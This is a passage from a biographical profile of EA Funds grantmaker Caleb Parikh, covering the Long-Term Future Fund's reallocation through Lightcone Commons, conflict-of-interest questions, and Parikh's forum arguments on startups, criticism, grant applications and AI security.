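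The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Parikh and the other managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, and gave about $0.9 million to TAIF so it could start making grants before it had raised much money of its own. Habryka expected roughly $2 million of the $2.8 million to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which would leave the managers about $0.8 million to grant directly.

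On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them and say how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Funders choose which evaluators to follow and how much to rely on them, or pick projects themselves. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

The platform can also arrange payments to individuals and companies, which suits the grants Parikh had found difficult at CEA. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, mostly from the technology billionaires Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz and two anonymous donors.

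Parikh and Habryka both had roles on more than one side of the arrangement. Habryka was an LTFF manager, ran the platform and was one of its evaluators. Parikh was also an evaluator, and led both the LTFF and the ARM Fund, which was contributing about $2 million more. Lightcone normally adds 5% to each grant, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. It waived both fees on the LTFF's money, giving up about $100,000, to avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest.

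One commenter welcomed this but thought it missed the larger problem. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers, which could bias decisions whether or not anyone charged a fee. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Parikh replied that they weren't sure how Lightcone Commons made such conflicts worse than the LTFF's normal process did, but agreed that conflicts of this kind were very common in grantmaking.

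That comparison is fair. The same managers would have known the same applicants under the old system, and on Lightcone Commons other funders and evaluators can see the rankings and, by default, who made them. But Parikh's reply did not address the managers' decision to send the money through a colleague's new platform. Waiving the fees removed the direct financial benefit, though a new platform still gains from having another funder in its first round.

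Most of the money has probably been allocated by now, but some of it may not have been paid out. Lightcone Commons aimed to announce its first grants by 23 October 2026, and by mid-November it had said the round was decided. Funders have two months to pay after they commit to their final allocations, so some payments may not be due until late December. The managers do not appear to have published an account of the grants they were making directly. TAIF was already counting on its seed grant at launch, and its first quarterly report is due before the end of the year.

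## What Parikh has argued in public

Most of Parikh's public writing is about fund business. Their forum profile shows 26 posts and 328 comments, but colleagues published many of the posts. The dated list under calebp ends in April 2025 and has 20 posts. Zhang is the listed author of ten and Parikh of seven. Four of Parikh's seven are about EA Funds, including the one on narrowly rejected grants. The other three are a joke, an event notice and an argument for starting companies. Parikh has made most of their other personal arguments in comments and "quick takes", short posts that the forum gathers on a page for each user.

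Parikh states in their profile that their opinions are their own unless they say otherwise, and they often specify the capacity in which they are writing. On LessWrong, calebp99 began a comment about the LTFF's need for money with "Speaking just for the Long-Term Future Fund". On the EA Forum, calebp told an independent researcher that building up savings should come before donating 10% of income, and added that this was not advice from a grantmaker.

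### A joke about doing too much good

The highest-scoring post on the list, *Saving drowning children in light of perilous maximisation* (2023), is an April Fools' joke. It parodies an essay in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, warned that trying to maximise the good is perilous. Parikh applied the warning to a thought experiment in which a passer-by can save a drowning child by sacrificing an expensive pair of shoes. If five children are drowning, Parikh advised saving three or four, which is still a lot of good but "not maximally large". If there is only one, the passer-by could move the child to shallower water "so they are only drowning a little bit", or roll a ten-sided die and save the child on an eight or lower.

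Commenters continued the joke, and one suggested making it 20% less funny to be safe. The post reveals little about Parikh's real view of Karnofsky's essay, but in it he makes fun of a crude reading that people should do less good even when doing more requires almost no sacrifice.

Parikh wrote more seriously about the demands of morality in a short post on their own giving, apparently from 2023. They donated but had not signed a pledge to give 10% of their income, and they suspected giving 10% would partly be a way to fit in and gain status. They were taking a pay cut of at least 10%, and thought their board would probably agree to double their salary if they negotiated hard. They did not know how much of this lost income to count as a donation.

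One commenter replied that regular giving protects people from slowly becoming less altruistic, and that grantmakers who give are more credible when they ask grantees to accept modest pay. Parikh wasn't worried about their own values slipping and didn't want grantees to feel pressure to take "shoestring salaries".

### Starting companies and projects

Parikh's fullest personal argument is *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, from 21 April 2025. Parikh often spoke to ambitious people who planned to start a charity, and thought many of them should start a fast-growing company. Parikh argued that companies can raise far more money, while a charity struggles to grow beyond about $30 million a year. Companies also get this money from investors who would otherwise do little good with it, while charities compete for money from donors who already spend it fairly well. Customers stop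 paying for a bad product, but few people complain about a free service, so a weak charity can survive for a long time. Company founders also learn a lot, and if they get rich they can fund charities themselves.

The best reply came from a user called huw, who had faced this choice and joined a mental health charity, Kaya Guides. Before deciding, huw estimated what each path might be worth in dollars of charitable value:

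| Path | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a charity through an incubator | $500,000 | $6 million |
| Founding a startup to give away the proceeds | $2 million | $56 million |
| Founding a health technology startup | $14 million | $21 million |

These numbers seem to favour Parikh, but they are rough. For the general startup, huw also gave a 5% chance of more than $11 billion, which implies a mean of at least about $550 million, so one of the figures must be wrong. Parikh found a more serious problem, which was that the charity's figure was money it might raise and spend, while the startup's was mostly money its founder might give away. A charity that takes money from effective donors first has to make up for what those donors would otherwise have funded. huw accepted that the model left this out, but thought Kaya Guides was unlikely to displace much other charitable work.

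huw's main worry was that investors would push a company to make money in ways that ruined its social value. Parikh doubted this, partly because companies rarely change direction sharply once they are large. But huw pointed out that the online therapy company BetterHelp had nearly doubled its prices in five years, apparently without paying its counsellors more. This is a good answer to Parikh's point, because a company can keep selling the same product and still put it out of reach of the people who most need it.

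Others thought most effective altruists would make poor company founders. Parikh mostly agreed, and said the post was a list of underrated advantages, not a balanced assessment. In the same thread, Chris Leong argued that the case is weaker if powerful AI is coming soon, because people should then work directly on what needs doing, even with poor feedback. Parikh thought having little time made it more important to build something people would use, but conceded that charities might still be better overall in that situation, especially for useful work that no customer will pay for.

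Parikh also raised the concern about feedback in an older short post, arguing against making it easier to start new organisations. Parikh thought the movement lacked founders because few people both knew an important area deeply and had a vision for a project. They also thought feedback in most of the movement's fields was too poor for people to learn by founding something, so people should usually work with experts first. In another post, Parikh doubted that one person could come up with a project and hand it to someone else to run, because a project needs constant correction by someone who understands why it should work.

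### Criticism of small projects

In a short post that is probably from 2025, Parikh called it "wild" how much the forum favours public criticism of projects. Parikh argued that the movement has too few good projects and that criticism discourages people from starting more. They also argued that almost no projects can do much harm and that criticism has rarely led to a clear improvement. In their view, it has also driven valuable people off the forum and was at least part of the reason the movement's largest donor left. Holly Elmore (2024) had similarly argued in *Criticism is sanctified in EA* that the benefits of criticism have to outweigh its downsides, as with any other intervention.

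Parikh later added that they had mostly meant criticism of effective altruist projects, particularly those with fewer than ten full-time staff. This narrower claim excludes some of the counterexamples commenters gave. One commenter named FTX as a project that did great harm. Another noted that GiveWell expected a critique to change some of its funding recommendations, and expected a prizewinning contest entry to change its estimate for a water treatment programme by roughly 5% to 10%. Parikh said the examples in the replies had made them slightly more positive about critical posts.

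A stronger objection, which also applies to small projects, is that if the prospect of criticism puts founders off, it should put off those with the most to hide or the weakest plans more than others. Parikh agreed that a lot depended on this, but thought that people who try hard to avoid criticism rarely do anything very useful, and that with so few people starting projects, criticism would have to be very good at picking out the bad ones. Neither side had evidence of how well criticism does this. Another commenter added that the fear of criticism may stop organisations from exaggerating their results. A search for projects that visibly improved would miss that benefit.

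A possible counterexample is Parikh's own complaint that the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, mixed some of the best jobs they knew of with others that were worthless or even harmful. They later used this complaint as an example in a short post about unproductive criticism, but in July 2024 they wrote that changes to the site had largely addressed it. They did not say that their post had prompted the changes, but this is at least a sign that improvements can accompany public complaints.

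Parikh still valued posts that checked published work and found specific errors. They objected more to complaints about bad management or high spending from people who had never run anything similar. They thought grantmakers should face the same test, and later made a related case for part-time fund managers.

### Advice to grant applicants

In an undated forum answer, Parikh said they liked applicants to approach several funders where possible and to have a concrete plan, even a basic one. In Parikh's view, applicants should describe anything they have already done to test the plan, such as studying the subject in their own time. They should explain why a grant would be better than a job, an internship or a training programme, or why they aren't ready for those yet. They should also show how the work would eventually lead to some benefit and how it fits into their career.

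Parikh stressed that people could get funding without doing any of this, but argued that applications often improved once people had thought about it. The advice probably helps most with early-career grants, where there is little past work to judge.

In a comment that seems to be from 2025, Parikh reported spending less than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF, and finding at least 14 doing clearly relevant work. Parikh took this as moderate evidence that the fund's grantees rarely ended up without a useful role in the field. Another user objected that people who win grants are unusually persistent and accomplished, so they would be the least likely to drop out. The check also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the grants helped.

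### Security and other remarks on AI

Outside grantmaking, Parikh's most sustained AI work has been on information security. *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum* (2023), which Parikh wrote with Wim van der Schoot, invited people to a half-day meeting in Las Vegas on 10 August 2023, just before the hacker convention DEF CON. Van der Schoot ran the meeting with support from EA Funds and CEA. The programme included a talk by Anthropic's head of information security and workshops on resisting attacks by nation states. The post contains almost no argument.

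*Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* (2024), the notice for the next year's event, explains the reasoning more clearly. Parikh organised the event with Jeffrey Ladish and a third person. They saw a significant chance that someone would develop transformative AI within ten years, and thought that preventing a catastrophe depended on securing such systems. Parikh also gave the opening remarks at the forum in August 2025, according to the AI Security Forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* (2025).

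In an undated short post, Parikh suggested that it might be stabilising for the United States to build secure data centres jointly with its allies, because the allies would gain bargaining power and could more easily check whether the US was keeping its promises about safe development. Cain Hillier, who worked on data centres in Australia, expected local opposition to sites under American control, and asked why the US would give its allies a way to spy on it. Parikh's proposal needs an answer to that second question, because the US would have to agree to it.

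Parikh's other remarks on AI don't form a worked-out position. In an undated comment, they disagreed with someone who had called a paper on the cost of computer vision systems irrelevant to existential risk. Parikh admitted they hadn't read the paper, but called forecasting AI progress "one of the most useful" kinds of safety work. In a 2026 discussion of AI and farmed animals, they wrote that biological humans were unlikely to disappear completely. They called this a nitpick and jokingly cited a television series in which a few people choose not to upload their minds.

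Around autumn 2025, replying to a discussion of a post by the philosopher William MacAskill, Parikh wrote that work on democracy, AI-driven persuasion and coups using AI was probably more useful at the margin than more work on alignment and control. Parikh still considered alignment a big part of making the future go well, and the grants Parikh had made were mostly for technical safety research and building up the field.

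Parikh has also worried about how AI systems might be treated. In an undated short post, Parikh argued that companies might soon run huge numbers of systems that could be conscious, with no reliable way to find out and a financial reason to ignore any complaints. One reply was that far more AIs would exist in the distant future, when AI could help settle the question. Parikh answered that bad practices could last, since markets had tolerated slavery and factory farming.

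In a post they called "very half baked", Parikh suggested that if AI is likely to make everyone richer, charities should be less excited about programmes that slowly raise poor people's incomes, such as deworming. A commenter pointed out that the argument requires AI to go well for poor people in particular. Parikh replied that the Industrial Revolution had probably reduced poverty more than any known health programme, but another user, Jason, noted that its benefits took a long time to spread.

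### The dispute over "EA Funds leadership"

Some views associated with Parikh come from someone else's notes. Joel Tan wrote *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024) for the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, on commission from Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors. The report assessed funding for projects that support the effective altruism movement. It attributed several views to "EA Funds leadership", including strong scepticism about research into which causes deserve priority and a belief that EA Funds' own funding was no more uncertain than before.

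In a comment on the report, Zhang objected that many of these views came from notes of one informal call with the project lead, who was Parikh at the time. Tan had not checked that the notes could be made public. According to Zhang, the project lead disputed almost all of the report's descriptions of what they had said. Zhang also called the claim about funding plainly false, and cited large grants to Rethink Priorities as evidence that EA Funds valued research on priorities.

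Tan stood by the notes, some of them verbatim, and said nobody had asked to keep the call private. But Tan acknowledged that the project lead might have made some of the remarks casually, not as firm views. A CEA employee who joined the discussion argued that the report should describe what EA Funds believed, whatever someone had said on the call. That seems right, because even good notes of one person's words can be a poor guide to an organisation's policy, especially when that person rejects the interpretation.

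Tan offered to remove a separate claim that CEA had stepped in to help evaluate EAIF grants, and another interviewee asked for small changes to their own comments. Tan did not agree to withdraw the disputed descriptions of EA Funds' views, and no general correction appears to be public.
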